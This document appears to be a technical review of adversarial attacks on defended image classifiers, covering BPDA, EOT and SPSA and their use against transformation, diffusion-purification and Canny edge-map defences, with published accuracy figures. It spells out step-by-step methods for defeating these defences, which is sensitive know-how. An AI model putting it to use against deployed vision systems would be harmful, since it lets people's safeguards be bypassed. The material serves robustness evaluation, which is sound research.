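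Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argue in *Feature Squeezing* that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the surplus. Feature squeezing reduces an image's bit depth or smooths it, which merges many different inputs into one. They used this mainly to detect attacks. If the classifier's outputs for the original and squeezed images differ by more than a set amount, the system rejects the image. Against eleven attacks by people unaware of the defence, a combination of squeezers detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while wrongly flagging about 5% of ordinary images. Xu and colleagues expected squeezing to make attacks harder even for someone who knew about it, but they left its robustness to such attackers to future work.

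### Replacing the missing gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences that depend on attackers lacking a good gradient. They call a gradient obfuscated when the defence's design makes it useless, and they distinguish three causes. Operations such as rounding shatter the gradient, making it zero, wrong or undefined. Random operations give a different gradient each time. Very long computations can make the gradient vanish or explode. To attack defences that shatter gradients, they use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

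Let u = t(x) be the transformed image. The chain rule splits the gradient that the attacker wants into two factors:

∇ₓL(f(t(x)), y) = Jₜ(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y).

The factor on the right says how the loss changes with the transformed image. It comes from the classifier and is usually fine. Jₜ(x) is the table of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel, and for a rounding step it consists entirely of zeros. The product is then zero as well, even though half of it contained useful information. BPDA replaces the faulty factor with the derivatives of a smooth function s that behaves roughly like t:

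∇ₓL ≈ Jₛ(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), evaluated at u = t(x).

One step of the attack goes as follows.

1. Apply the real transformation t to the current image.
2. Run the classifier on the result and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss back to the transformed image.
4. Multiply it by the derivatives of s.
5. Move the original image a small step in that direction, and pull it back inside the budget if necessary.

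If t is supposed to clean up an image without changing it much, then t(x) is close to x and the attacker can let s be the identity function, s(x) = x. Step 4 is then unnecessary, and the attacker takes the gradient at the transformed image and applies it to the original.

For example, suppose a single pixel x passes through t(x) = round(4x)/4, which rounds to the nearest quarter, and the loss grows as the pixel gets brighter. At x = 0.60 the output is 0.50, and it stays there if x moves slightly either way, so the true gradient is zero. If the attacker replaces t with the identity when computing the gradient, the gradient at 0.50 is positive, so the attacker increases x. Steps of 0.01 to 0.61 and then 0.62 don't change the output. The third step, to 0.63, crosses the rounding boundary at 0.625, so a total change of 0.03 in the pixel raises the output by 0.25, to 0.75.

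When pixel values are rounded to the nearest 0.25, a change of less than 0.125 to a pixel that starts at 0.50 disappears. But a pixel that crosses a rounding boundary jumps by 0.25, and on average these jumps make up for the changes that are lost. If many pixels have values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each is raised by 0.03, then 0.03/0.25 = 12% of them cross a boundary, because the boundaries are 0.25 apart. The average change after rounding is 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, the same as before rounding. Rounding therefore gives no protection on average to a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values. Merging many inputs into one, as feature squeezing does, leaves fewer distinct images but puts larger gaps between them. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real networks are not linear and real pictures don't spread their values evenly. It is consistent with the results of Guo and colleagues,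 who attacked networks retrained with bit-depth reduction and found the defence weak even though the attacks ignored the rounding.

The attacker has to keep the real transformation on the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function on both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another, because the attacker was then optimising against a different system from the one being defended. They also needed more steps than usual because each approximate gradient is slightly inaccurate.

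The replacement doesn't have to be the identity function. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every level that the value exceeds. The output looks nothing like the input, so the researchers replaced each sudden step with a ramp. Canny's thresholds are also sudden steps, and its edge maps also look nothing like the original photographs.

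### Random transformations and estimates without gradients

Random defences need a different remedy. A perturbation computed for one random crop may do nothing for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over k draws of the transformation, t₁ to tₖ:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(tᵢ(x)), y).

Averaging the gradient over random draws of the transformation tends to cancel the parts specific to each draw and leaves the parts common to all draws. If the transformation is also non-differentiable, the attacker applies BPDA within each draw and then averages the resulting gradients.

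"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" describes a defence that resizes each image to a random size and pads it with zeros at a random position. The paper's strongest attack used a small fixed set of these patterns and left the network with 32.8% accuracy. The paper called an attack over a larger set "computationally impossible" and added that it might not converge anyway. Athalye and colleagues drew fresh patterns at each step of their attack and brought accuracy to 0%. An attacker doesn't have to try every pattern, because averaging the gradient over a moderate sample at each step gives a usable direction.

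Some attackers have no gradient to repair, either because they can only see the system's outputs or because nobody has found a good replacement for t. They can use simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), the method with which Uesato and colleagues broke several input-cleaning defences. It picks a vector v by setting each entry to +1 or −1 at random and measures the loss on either side of the image:

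ĝ = v · [L(x + c·v) − L(x − c·v)] / 2c.

One such estimate is very noisy, so the attacker averages many of them. Each takes two runs of the defended system, however many pixels the image has. The result also depends on the distance c. At x = 0.60 in the rounding example, an attacker using c = 0.01 gets the same output at 0.59 and 0.61 and learns nothing, while one using c = 0.05 compares 0.55 with 0.65 and finds the jump. A small c is less of a problem with a full image, because some of its pixels always lie close to a boundary.

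Randomness also interferes with SPSA, since the two losses it compares may differ only because the defence drew different transformations. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) cites an earlier claim that randomisation is the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail. An attacker with a private copy of the system can use the same draw for both measurements, but one who can only send queries has to average over many more queries.

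None of this is necessary for a fixed transformation that is easy to differentiate, such as PCA, because an attacker can compute the exact gradient through it.

### The defences of 2018 under attack

Athalye and colleagues reproduced the results of Guo and colleagues on another network, Inception-v3. They then attacked cropping with EOT alone, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction with BPDA using the identity function, and total variance minimisation and quilting with both methods. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they chose a wrong label at random and tried to make the system output it, which is harder than causing just any error. They succeeded every time, and the accuracy of the strongest defence fell to 0%.

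Guo and colleagues measure a perturbation by its length relative to that of the image, ‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂, and ran their main comparisons at 0.06. Athalye and colleagues needed only 0.01 for their attack, the smallest value that Guo and colleagues had considered. Athalye and colleagues also express this budget as a typical change per pixel, but give it as 0.005 in one place and 0.05 in another. Only 0.005 is plausible, because it implies a typical pixel value of 0.5, while 0.05 would imply a value of about 5 on a scale that ends at 1. The typical change was therefore a little over one grey level out of 255.

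They applied the same methods to other defences from the same conference. L∞ budgets of 0.031 are about 8/255.

| Defence | Images and budget | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance minimisation, quilting | ImageNet, relative L2 of 0.01 | over 60% for the strongest | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L∞ of 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
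| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 0.031 | 50% | 0% | BPDA with a ramp |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 0.031 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and they could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its creators had reported.

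Adding a transformation to adversarial training can reduce robustness. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had scored 80% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031, but BPDA cut this to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. The attack used in training worked poorly against the encoding, so the network learned to resist only weak adversarial examples.

Guo and colleagues replied, in a comment that Athalye and colleagues include in a footnote, that the defence may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the quilting works. This has some merit, because a defender could replace a secret patch library after a leak. But the claim still needs testing against an attacker who knows the method and builds a similar library from other photographs.

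### Piling up random transformations

If one random transformation is not enough, a defender might try many, as Raff and colleagues did in 2019 with the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). BaRT randomly selects transformations from a large pool and applies them in random order, each with a random strength. The pool includes JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising. Raff and colleagues tested BaRT against an attack combining BPDA and EOT, and reported accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training under attack.

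BaRT's creators had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation, so that an attack could get a gradient through it. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) checked how good these imitations were. They rebuilt BaRT, because its creators could not release the code, and attacked it on ten ImageNet classes using 40 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table gives the rebuilt system's accuracy.

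| Gradient used for the transformations | All of BaRT | Only its differentiable transformations |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Mostly from imitation networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, imitation elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact | – | 26.1% |

Applying BPDA doesn't guarantee a strong attack. The trained imitations did worse than ignoring the transformations. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while cropping an image 224 pixels wide can move its contents much further. Sitawarin and colleagues also point out that the imitations were trained on unaltered images but had to work on images that other transformations had already changed, and that one poor gradient in a chain can spoil the rest.

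They then built the best version of the defence they could, using 33 differentiable transformations, two of them edge detectors. An automatic search chose how often and how strongly to apply each. The system's accuracy was 89.0% on clean images, 70.8% under standard EOT and 6.3% under a better attack.

Both attacks had exact gradients, so the difference in their results came from how well they handled noise. Standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. The new attack averages the network's raw scores first, then measures how far the highest-scoring wrong class is ahead of the right one, which gives steadier gradients. It also gives more weight to the parts of the network's gradient that vary least between draws, and it combines several running averages of past steps. With only the last of these changes, accuracy fell more slowly, and only to 23%. On CIFAR-10, where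 the search produced a weaker defence, the gap between the attacks was much smaller (33.8% against 29.9%).

A conventional adversarially trained network kept 37.1% accuracy under attack on the same ten ImageNet classes and 45.3% on CIFAR-10. Adding adversarial training to the random defence raised its accuracy to 8.7% and 41.3%, respectively. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the poor ImageNet result to the amount of computation training requires. Their attack needs over a thousand steps to reach full strength, but they could run only 50 for each training example.

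In *DRIFT* (2025), attacks with BPDA and EOT again broke older defences, leaving JPEG compression with 0% accuracy on four networks and BaRT with at most about 11%. The paper also introduces a new transformation defence and reports 60.2% accuracy for it under PGD and 58.7% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, both with BPDA and EOT. These scores may overstate its robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues found that AutoAttack with EOT left their tuned defence at 85.5% accuracy, when the true figure was at most 6.3%. A high score under a standard attack is therefore weak evidence for any defence that relies on randomness.

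### Purifying images with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from images, and it can generate new pictures by starting from pure noise. A diffusion purifier uses it to clean suspicious ones. It first mixes the input with random noise:

x* = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise.

The number α is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more noise. The defender hopes that the noise masks the perturbation but preserves the main content. The model then removes the noise in dozens or hundreds of small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Most evaluations examine DiffPure, a 2022 version of this defence.

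Every step of this process is differentiable, so an attacker needs no replacement function. The obstacle is memory: the usual way of computing a gradient stores every intermediate result of every step. Evaluators therefore fell back on approximations. BPDA with the identity is a poor one in this case. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares what different purifiers do to clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression return almost the same picture, while diffusion makes substantial changes to its structure even when there is nothing to remove. (Canny's algorithm changes a picture far more than that, so the identity is a doubtful choice there too.)

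Checkpointing solves the memory problem. The attacker stores only the image after each step and, during the backward pass, recomputes the details of one step at a time. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used it on 510 CIFAR-10 images. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, used it on 256, with a larger classifier, after finding errors in earlier implementations. In one of these, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. The table shows how these attacks affected DiffPure's accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

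| Attack | Who measured it | How they scored it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | Du and colleagues | 50 purifications combined | 86.1% |
| Approximate gradient (adjoint method) | DiffPure's creators | their own procedure | 70.6% |
| DiffAttack, an earlier specialised attack | Du and colleagues | 50 purifications combined | 61.6% |
| Full gradient | Du and colleagues | 50 purifications combined | 42.8% |
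| Full gradient | Kassis and colleagues | majority vote of 10 purifications | 39.5% |
| Full gradient | Kassis and colleagues | wrong if any of 10 purifications fails | 17.2% |

The same defence looks robust or mediocre depending on how the attacker computes the gradient. The two independent full-gradient results under combined scoring are close, so around 40% is fairly credible as an upper bound. Diffusion purification therefore kept some accuracy against a well-designed attack, whereas quilting fell to zero. However, 40% is below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept at the same budget in 2017, although the purifier has a higher clean accuracy of about 93%.

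How the defence is scored matters because the purifier is random. DiffPure purifies an image once and accepts the result. If an attacker can submit the same image ten times, as a spammer can, the defence only has to fail once, so 17.2% is the relevant figure. Kassis and colleagues recommend that defenders purify several copies and take a majority vote, which more than doubles the accuracy but multiplies the computation needed for every classification.

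They also attacked the majority vote with smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels, which noise masks less easily. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. This attack limits the change with a measure of perceived similarity instead of an L∞ or L2 budget, so the result doesn't contradict the 39.5%, but it shows how much that figure depends on the type of perturbation.

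Other purifiers have lost more accuracy. Du and colleagues tested one that uses 1,500 small random steps to move an image towards those its model scores as typical. Its accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under the full gradient. MimicDiffusion reported more than 92% accuracy for a purifier that generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance. The gradient of this purifier depends on second derivatives, which standard software doesn't compute by default. When Kassis and colleagues enabled them, accuracy dropped to 25.8% by majority vote and 2.7% if any failure counts.

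Some defenders accept these criticisms. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes an improved purifier, calls previous tests of DiffPure insufficient and uses full gradients with many random draws. Others still use approximate gradients. *NADD* (2026) computes them through a shortened version of the process, with 20 draws per step, on 512 images. This is a much better approximation than BPDA. For another purifier, Kassis and colleagues found 24.5% in the literature for the shortened process and measured 19.5% with exact gradients.

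Purifiers are hard to test with full-gradient attacks, in large part because the attacks need so much memory and computing time. The DRIFT paper left DiffPure out of its comparison because the attack needed more memory than was available. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a full-gradient attack on a purifier with only nine steps processed 16 images a day on a high-end graphics processor and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers with a shorter process were more vulnerable, and attributed this partly to their gradients being easier to compute. If so, purifiers with a longer process appear more robust partly because they are harder to test.

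An attack with exact gradients may still miss the worst perturbation. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web-shop pages for AI agents, using exact gradients through every denoising step and BPDA only for JPEG compression. Running the attack longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and another's by 15. On ten pages, the researchers raised the budget to 128/255, enough to turn any page uniformly grey, and the two purifiers still scored 30% and 35%. Lucky guesses could explain some of that remaining accuracy, but the attack probably also missed perturbations that would have worked.

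Researchers also disagree about why purification works. The original explanation was that the diffusion model pulls an adversarial image back towards natural ones. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested this by giving the attacker the random draws in advance, and concluded that purifiers mostly rely on randomness to evade attack and have little ability to remove perturbations. Kassis and colleagues go further, arguing that because the diffusion model is itself a neural network, an attacker with accurate gradients can steer it into producing images the classifier misclassifies.

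The 2024 paper proposes training the purifier on adversarial perturbations so that it learns to remove them. *TARO* (2026) confirms that the smooth attack from Kassis and colleagues leaves two standard purifiers with 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and reports that a new purifier remains substantially more robust to it. The new purifier also withstood images built against DiffPure, but this shows only that it copes with perturbations aimed at a different system.

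## Attacking a classifier trained on edge maps

To attack a classifier that receives only Canny edges, a white-box attacker has to trace the loss gradient from the classifier's output back to the photograph. Several steps in Canny's algorithm interrupt this. BPDA can get around those steps, but only if the attacker has a good replacement for each one.

### Where Canny's algorithm blocks the gradient

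The early steps are easy to differentiate. Blurring and the Sobel kernels are weighted sums, so their derivatives are the weights. The edge strength G = √(Gx² + Gy²) has a derivative everywhere except in perfectly flat areas, where G is zero, and adding a tiny constant under the root fixes that. The later steps are harder because they involve yes-or-no decisions. Kornia, a library of image-processing tools for neural networks, returns both the edge strengths and the final edge map, but according to its documentation the edge map is not differentiable.

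The table lists replacements an attacker could use for each of these steps on the backward pass. They are based on what each step computes and don't describe any one published attack.

| Step | Why it blocks the loss gradient | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maximum suppression | It multiplies each edge strength by 1 or 0. Suppressed pixels pass nothing back, and the choice between 1 and 0 has no slope. | Reuse the ones and zeros from the forward pass, or compare each pixel with its neighbours smoothly |
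| Upper and lower thresholds | The output jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. | An S-shaped curve centred on each threshold |
| Hysteresis | It searches for chains of connected pixels and answers yes or no. | Reuse the connections from the forward pass, or let strength spread gradually from strong pixels to weak neighbours |

The width of the S-shaped curve matters. A common choice is

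s(G) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G − θ)/τ)),

where θ is the threshold and τ sets the width. Take θ = 100 and compare an edge of strength 103 with one of strength 160. With τ = 10, the curve is about 100 times steeper at 103 than at 160. With τ = 40, it is only 1.7 times steeper. PGD uses just the sign of the final gradient, so the overall size is irrelevant. But each pixel in the photograph affects several pixels in the edge map, and the steeper slopes decide which way it moves. A narrow curve therefore directs the attack at edges that are already close to the threshold and nearly ignores the edge at 160, although a budget of 8 grey levels can bring that edge down to 96. A wide curve takes both into account but resembles the real threshold less.

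Hysteresis is the hardest step to replace well, because the attacker needs to find the few strong pixels that keep a long outline in the map. If the replacement reuses the connections from the forward pass, the gradient doesn't show that these pixels matter more than the others, so the attacker may weaken them only by luck. If the replacement instead spreads strength gradually along the outline, the loss gradient follows the same path back to those pixels.

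### A hardened edge detector

In *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?* (2021), Sun, Li and colleagues report the most thorough attack on an edge-based classifier, their own EdgeNetRob. The system is an ordinary classifier trained on edge maps. They argued that an attacker who can change each pixel only slightly will find it very hard to make a particular edge pixel appear or vanish. They tested this by attacking the whole system with BPDA, using a differentiable version of Canny they built for the purpose.

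The table gives the classifier's accuracy on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, with three edge detectors and an L∞ budget of 25/255. RCF is a neural network that detects edges.

| Attack | RCF | Canny | Robust Canny |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.15% | 88.32% | 87.00% |
| FGSM | 50.07% | 66.98% | 79.03% |
| PGD-10 | 3.37% | 54.07% | 78.53% |
| PGD-40 | 0.18% | 39.99% | 76.75% |

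Plain Canny is much harder to attack than RCF, but it still loses more than half of its accuracy. An attacker can therefore often disturb the edge map enough to change the classifier's answer. Single-step FGSM fails to expose most of this weakness.

In response, Sun and colleagues designed Robust Canny, which adds a noise-masking stage between the Sobel kernels and non-maximum suppression. This stage sets every edge strength below a level α to zero, which is meant to remove small adversarial changes before they reach the later steps. Sun and colleagues also found that a wider blur and higher thresholds make the detector more robust but somewhat reduce clean accuracy, so they chose these settings with robustness in mind.

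The mask alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Suppose α is 80 and the lower threshold is 100. A pixel of strength 70 would have failed the lower threshold anyway, so setting it to zero early removes no edge. It doesn't affect the suppression of other pixels either, because a pixel survives that step by being stronger than its neighbours, and any pixel above 80 is already stronger than one at 70. The final edge map is the same with or without the mask. If α is higher than the lower threshold, the mask has the same effect as raising that threshold to α. (Some versions of Canny compare each pixel with a blend of neighbouring values, and there the mask could change a few pixels.)

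The rise from 39.99% to 76.75% has two likely explanations. Robust Canny may have had stricter settings than plain Canny, which would also fit its slightly lower clean accuracy. Or the mask may have weakened the attack. If the attacker's differentiable version of the detector includes the mask, no gradient passes back from any pixel below α, including faint edges that the attacker could have strengthened. To distinguish between these explanations, a tester could build adversarial images against an unmasked detector with the same blur and effective thresholds, then run them through Robust Canny. The two detectors produce the same map, so an image that fools the classifier with one also fools it with the other.

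Stricter settings could give real protection on Fashion MNIST, because its clothes appear on a black background. A black pixel can only become brighter, so without blur, an attacker with a budget of 25 can create an edge strength of at most about 112 in the empty background. If a garment is 200 grey levels brighter than the background, its outline has a strength of about 800, which the attacker can reduce only to about 600. With both thresholds between 112 and 600, the attacker can neither remove that outline nor add edges to the empty background. Seams, collars and other details inside the garment have less contrast and remain open to attack.

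Nobody appears to have published an independent retest of Robust Canny. The 2023 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* covers EdgeNetRob but only summarises the original findings. The figures for Robust Canny therefore rest on a single attack by the detector's own designers, and the accuracy of many defences in the previous section collapsed when someone else attacked them.

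### Edge maps against adversarial training

Sun and colleagues compared their system with adversarial training on five datasets, including CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. On ImageNet they used a variant of adversarial training that needs less computation. The table also includes EdgeGANRob, a version of the system that adds colour and texture back to the edge map before classification. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-40. The undefended networks scored below 0.5% on every dataset under the same attack.

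| Dataset and budget | Undefended (clean only) | Adversarial training | EdgeNetRob | EdgeGANRob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, 25/255 | 92.88% | 86.99% → 72.62% | 87.00% → 76.75% | 87.14% → 72.69% |
| CelebA, 8/255 | 98.30% | 92.75% → 81.31% | 94.51% → 82.81% | 95.88% → 84.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.89% | 76.50% → 44.15% | 79.21% → 33.08% | 76.25% → 37.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 4/255 | 58.55% | 48.10% → 22.31% | 48.20% → 19.53% | 44.30% → 13.55% |
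| ImageNet, 4/255 | 76.40% | 55.45% → 30.20% | 64.13% → 22.73% | – |

Under attack, EdgeNetRob matches or beats adversarial training on clothes and faces, where outlines are clear and backgrounds are fairly simple, but does worse on the three datasets of varied photographs. Its clean accuracy is higher on all five datasets, though the difference is negligible on Fashion MNIST and Tiny ImageNet. It also takes less computation to train because it doesn't need adversarial examples.

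Sun and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as minor, while the survey calls it significant. "Minor" is fair only where the images have clear edges. Compared with an undefended network, EdgeNetRob loses about 4 percentage points on CelebA and 6 on Fashion MNIST, but 10 to 13 on the three photographic datasets.

EdgeNetRob's lead over adversarial training depends heavily on how long the attack runs. The next table shows this lead under each attack, in percentage points.

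| Dataset | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | +0.04 | +3.74 | +4.13 |
| CelebA | +3.30 | +1.81 | +1.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | +6.94 | −0.54 | −11.07 |
| Tiny ImageNet | +9.10 | +0.87 | −2.78 |
| ImageNet | +4.48 | +0.75 | −7.47 |

Under FGSM, EdgeNetRob was more accurate than adversarial training on all three datasets. With ten steps of PGD, the two defences were about level on the photographic datasets, and with forty steps, EdgeNetRob was behind on all three. On CIFAR-10, EdgeNetRob's accuracy fell from 45.26% to 33.08% between PGD-10 and PGD-40, while that of adversarial training fell from 45.80% to 44.15%.

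The 12-point fall means that the attack on EdgeNetRob was still finding new adversarial examples when it stopped. More steps, random restarts or a better replacement for Canny would probably find others, so the system's true robust accuracy is likely to be well below 33.08%. The attack on the adversarially trained network had almost stopped making progress, so 44.15% is a tighter upper bound on that network's robust accuracy. It is also close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured on their own network.

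On Fashion MNIST and CelebA, EdgeNetRob lost less than 2 points when the attack went from ten to forty steps, much like adversarial training. This is a better sign but not conclusive, because an attack also stops making progress when its gradient is misleading. Sun and colleagues also ran SPSA, which needs no gradient, and found that the edge systems did better under it than adversarial training did. They take this as evidence that their main attack is strong. However, the small random changes that SPSA relies on often leave an edge map unchanged, so a good score under SPSA is weak evidence.

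An attack on an edge-based classifier could also improve the defence. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes a form of adversarial training in which BPDA generates the training examples. A defender could train EdgeNetRob this way. Sun and colleagues compared edges with adversarial training but did not combine the two.

### Adding detail back to the edge map

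On CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, EdgeNetRob's classifier uses both Canny edges and features from a three-layer CNN trained to extract edges. Sun and colleagues added the CNN features because they found that Robust Canny left out too much of these images. They report the effect on CIFAR-10.

| Input to the classifier | Clean accuracy | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Canny edges | 67.85% | 36.31% |
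| CNN edges | 87.11% | 0.82% |
| Both | 79.21% | 33.08% |

Adding the CNN features raises clean accuracy by 11 points and lowers robust accuracy by 3. This seems a good trade if the robust figures are accurate, but both come from an attack that may not have converged. Robust Canny by itself, the purest test of a Canny-based classifier, does worse than adversarial training on both measures, with 67.85% clean accuracy against 76.50% and 36.31% robust accuracy against 44.15%.

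The CNN edge maps fail badly under attack even though they carry the most information about the picture. Canny's kernels have fixed weights and cover a few pixels each, which limits how much a small perturbation can change their output. A trained CNN has no such limit unless someone adds one, and an attacker can also compute its exact gradient.

EdgeGANRob uses a generator to fill in the missing detail. The generator is part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Sun and colleagues first trained the generator to turn edge maps into realistic colour pictures. They then trained it together with the classifier, adding the classification error to the generator's loss so that its pictures would be easy to classify as well as realistic.

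The generator works only from the edges, so the painted picture can't contain any more information about the original than they do. The colours are guesses, and they help only if they make the information in the edges easier for a classifier to use. They helped slightly on CelebA, where clean accuracy rose by 1.4 points, and barely at all on Fashion MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points.

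The effect on robustness is just as uneven. Under PGD-40, EdgeGANRob did better than EdgeNetRob on CelebA and CIFAR-10, and worse on Fashion MNIST and Tiny ImageNet. The generator is an ordinary differentiable network, so it adds no obstacle for an attacker who has already got through Canny. But altering a few edge pixels can change its output a lot, which gives the attacker another weakness to exploit.

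Sun and colleagues also tested both systems against ordinary image faults, such as fog, blur and noise, and against backdoors. On images with these faults, EdgeNetRob raised accuracy from 67.15% to 71.73% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 27.43% to 22.60% on Tiny ImageNet. A backdoor is a small pattern that someone plants in the training data so that any image containing it later gets the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor that worked on over 99% of images in an ordinary network worked on about 10% with EdgeNetRob. On Tiny ImageNet, one pattern still worked on 56% of images. Edge detection can erase a faint planted pattern because the attacker didn't design it to survive edge detection.

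### Attacking an imitation of Canny

Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, also tested edge maps against attackers who know about them, but reached a more favourable conclusion because the attacks were different. Borji built adversarial images against differentiable edge detectors, then checked whether they also worked against real Canny.

One experiment used HED, a neural network that detects edges, as the substitute. Borji trained a classifier on HED's maps and attacked it on 500 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a budget of 8/255. PGD-5 reduced its accuracy from 79.3% to 0.3%. The same adversarial images reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on Canny maps from 76.7% to 54.8%. The Canny classifier therefore lost about 22 percentage points to an attack aimed at a different edge detector and classifier, although Borji interprets the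 result as a failure to transfer.

HED's edge maps look quite different from Canny's, so Borji also trained a small network to imitate Canny on MNIST digits. The experiment had four stages.

1. Train the imitation to turn each digit into its Canny edge map.
2. Train a classifier on the imitation's output.
3. Attack the imitation and this classifier together, using FGSM and PGD-40.
4. Run the resulting images through real Canny and give the edge maps to a classifier trained on real Canny maps.

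The attacks worked very well on the imitation, but the classifier that used real Canny kept high accuracy. Borji attributes this to Canny's binary output. Binary output makes transfer harder but doesn't prevent attacks in general, because the Canny maps that Sun and colleagues attacked on Fashion MNIST were also binary.

BPDA can succeed where this attack fails because it keeps the real system in the loop. Let t be real Canny, s the imitation, f the classifier under attack and g the classifier trained on the imitation's maps. The two attacks follow these gradients:

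Attack on the imitation: Jₛ(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(g(u), y), evaluated at u = s(x)

BPDA: Jₛ(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), evaluated at u = t(x).

Both attacks use the imitation's derivatives, but BPDA takes the rest of the gradient from the target classifier, evaluated at the real edge map that classifier receives.

Suppose the imitation draws an edge of strength 160 as a grey of 0.95 and an edge of strength 120 as 0.73. An attacker who weakens many edges from 160 to 120 makes the whole drawing fade, which may be enough to fool g. But if real Canny's lower threshold is 100 and the edges connect to strong ones, it draws them as fully white in both cases, so neither the map nor f's output changes. An attacker using only the imitation would count this as a success, even though the image has no effect on f. With BPDA, the attacker runs real Canny after every step, sees that f's loss hasn't changed, and keeps altering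 the image until edges begin to disappear from the real map.

Borji's imitation also probably misrepresented how individual pixels affect the edges. According to the published code, it compresses each 784-pixel digit into 64 numbers and draws the edges from those. In real Canny, the strength of an edge depends only on the pixels around it. A network with such a bottleneck can produce convincing edge maps while its derivatives are quite different from Canny's, and an attacker needs only the derivatives. BPDA with this imitation might therefore have been weak as well, as it was with trained imitations when Sitawarin and colleagues attacked BaRT. For Canny, an attacker can avoid the problem by keeping the exact blur and Sobel kernels and replacing only the later steps.

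Borji's code includes a script called BPDA.py, but Borji says in the accompanying notes that it runs a substitute attack and admits that the name may be a bad one.

### Photographs with an edge channel

Borji's main proposal keeps the photograph and adds its edge map as an extra channel, then trains the network adversarially. Before classifying an image, the system discards the edge map that came with it and computes a new one. The results on CIFAR-10 under PGD-40 look impressive. At a budget of 8/255, a network trained adversarially on photographs alone scored 45.0%, and the one with recomputed edges scored 66.1%. Borji cites about 67% as the best robust accuracy reported at that budget.

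The attack behind this figure treated the edge map as an input that the attacker could edit directly. It computed a perturbation for the photograph and the edge map together, but the system then discarded the edited edge map and recomputed the edges. Without this step, the same network scores only 15.5%. Recomputing the edges therefore accounts for all of the gain, and it works by removing one of two changes that were designed to work together.

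A real attacker can't edit the edge map, so the defender is right to recompute it. But an attacker who knows about this step would look for changes to the photograph that make Canny produce a harmful edge map. Such an attack could damage the edge channel more than Borji's did. His could change each edge pixel by at most 8/255, whereas a small change to the photograph can flip an edge pixel from black to white. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 66.1% and could be below 15.5%.

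Borji suggests that the edge map works like a checksum that the network relies on when the photograph is misleading. Some evidence for this comes from Fashion MNIST, where a network trained against PGD at a budget of 64/255 kept 76.0% accuracy when Borji blanked out the photograph and 44.7% when he blanked out the edges. A network trained at 8/255 showed the reverse, with 24.6% accuracy without the photograph and 71.7% without the edges. So a network trained to resist large perturbations depends more on its edge map, which also makes the edge map a better target.

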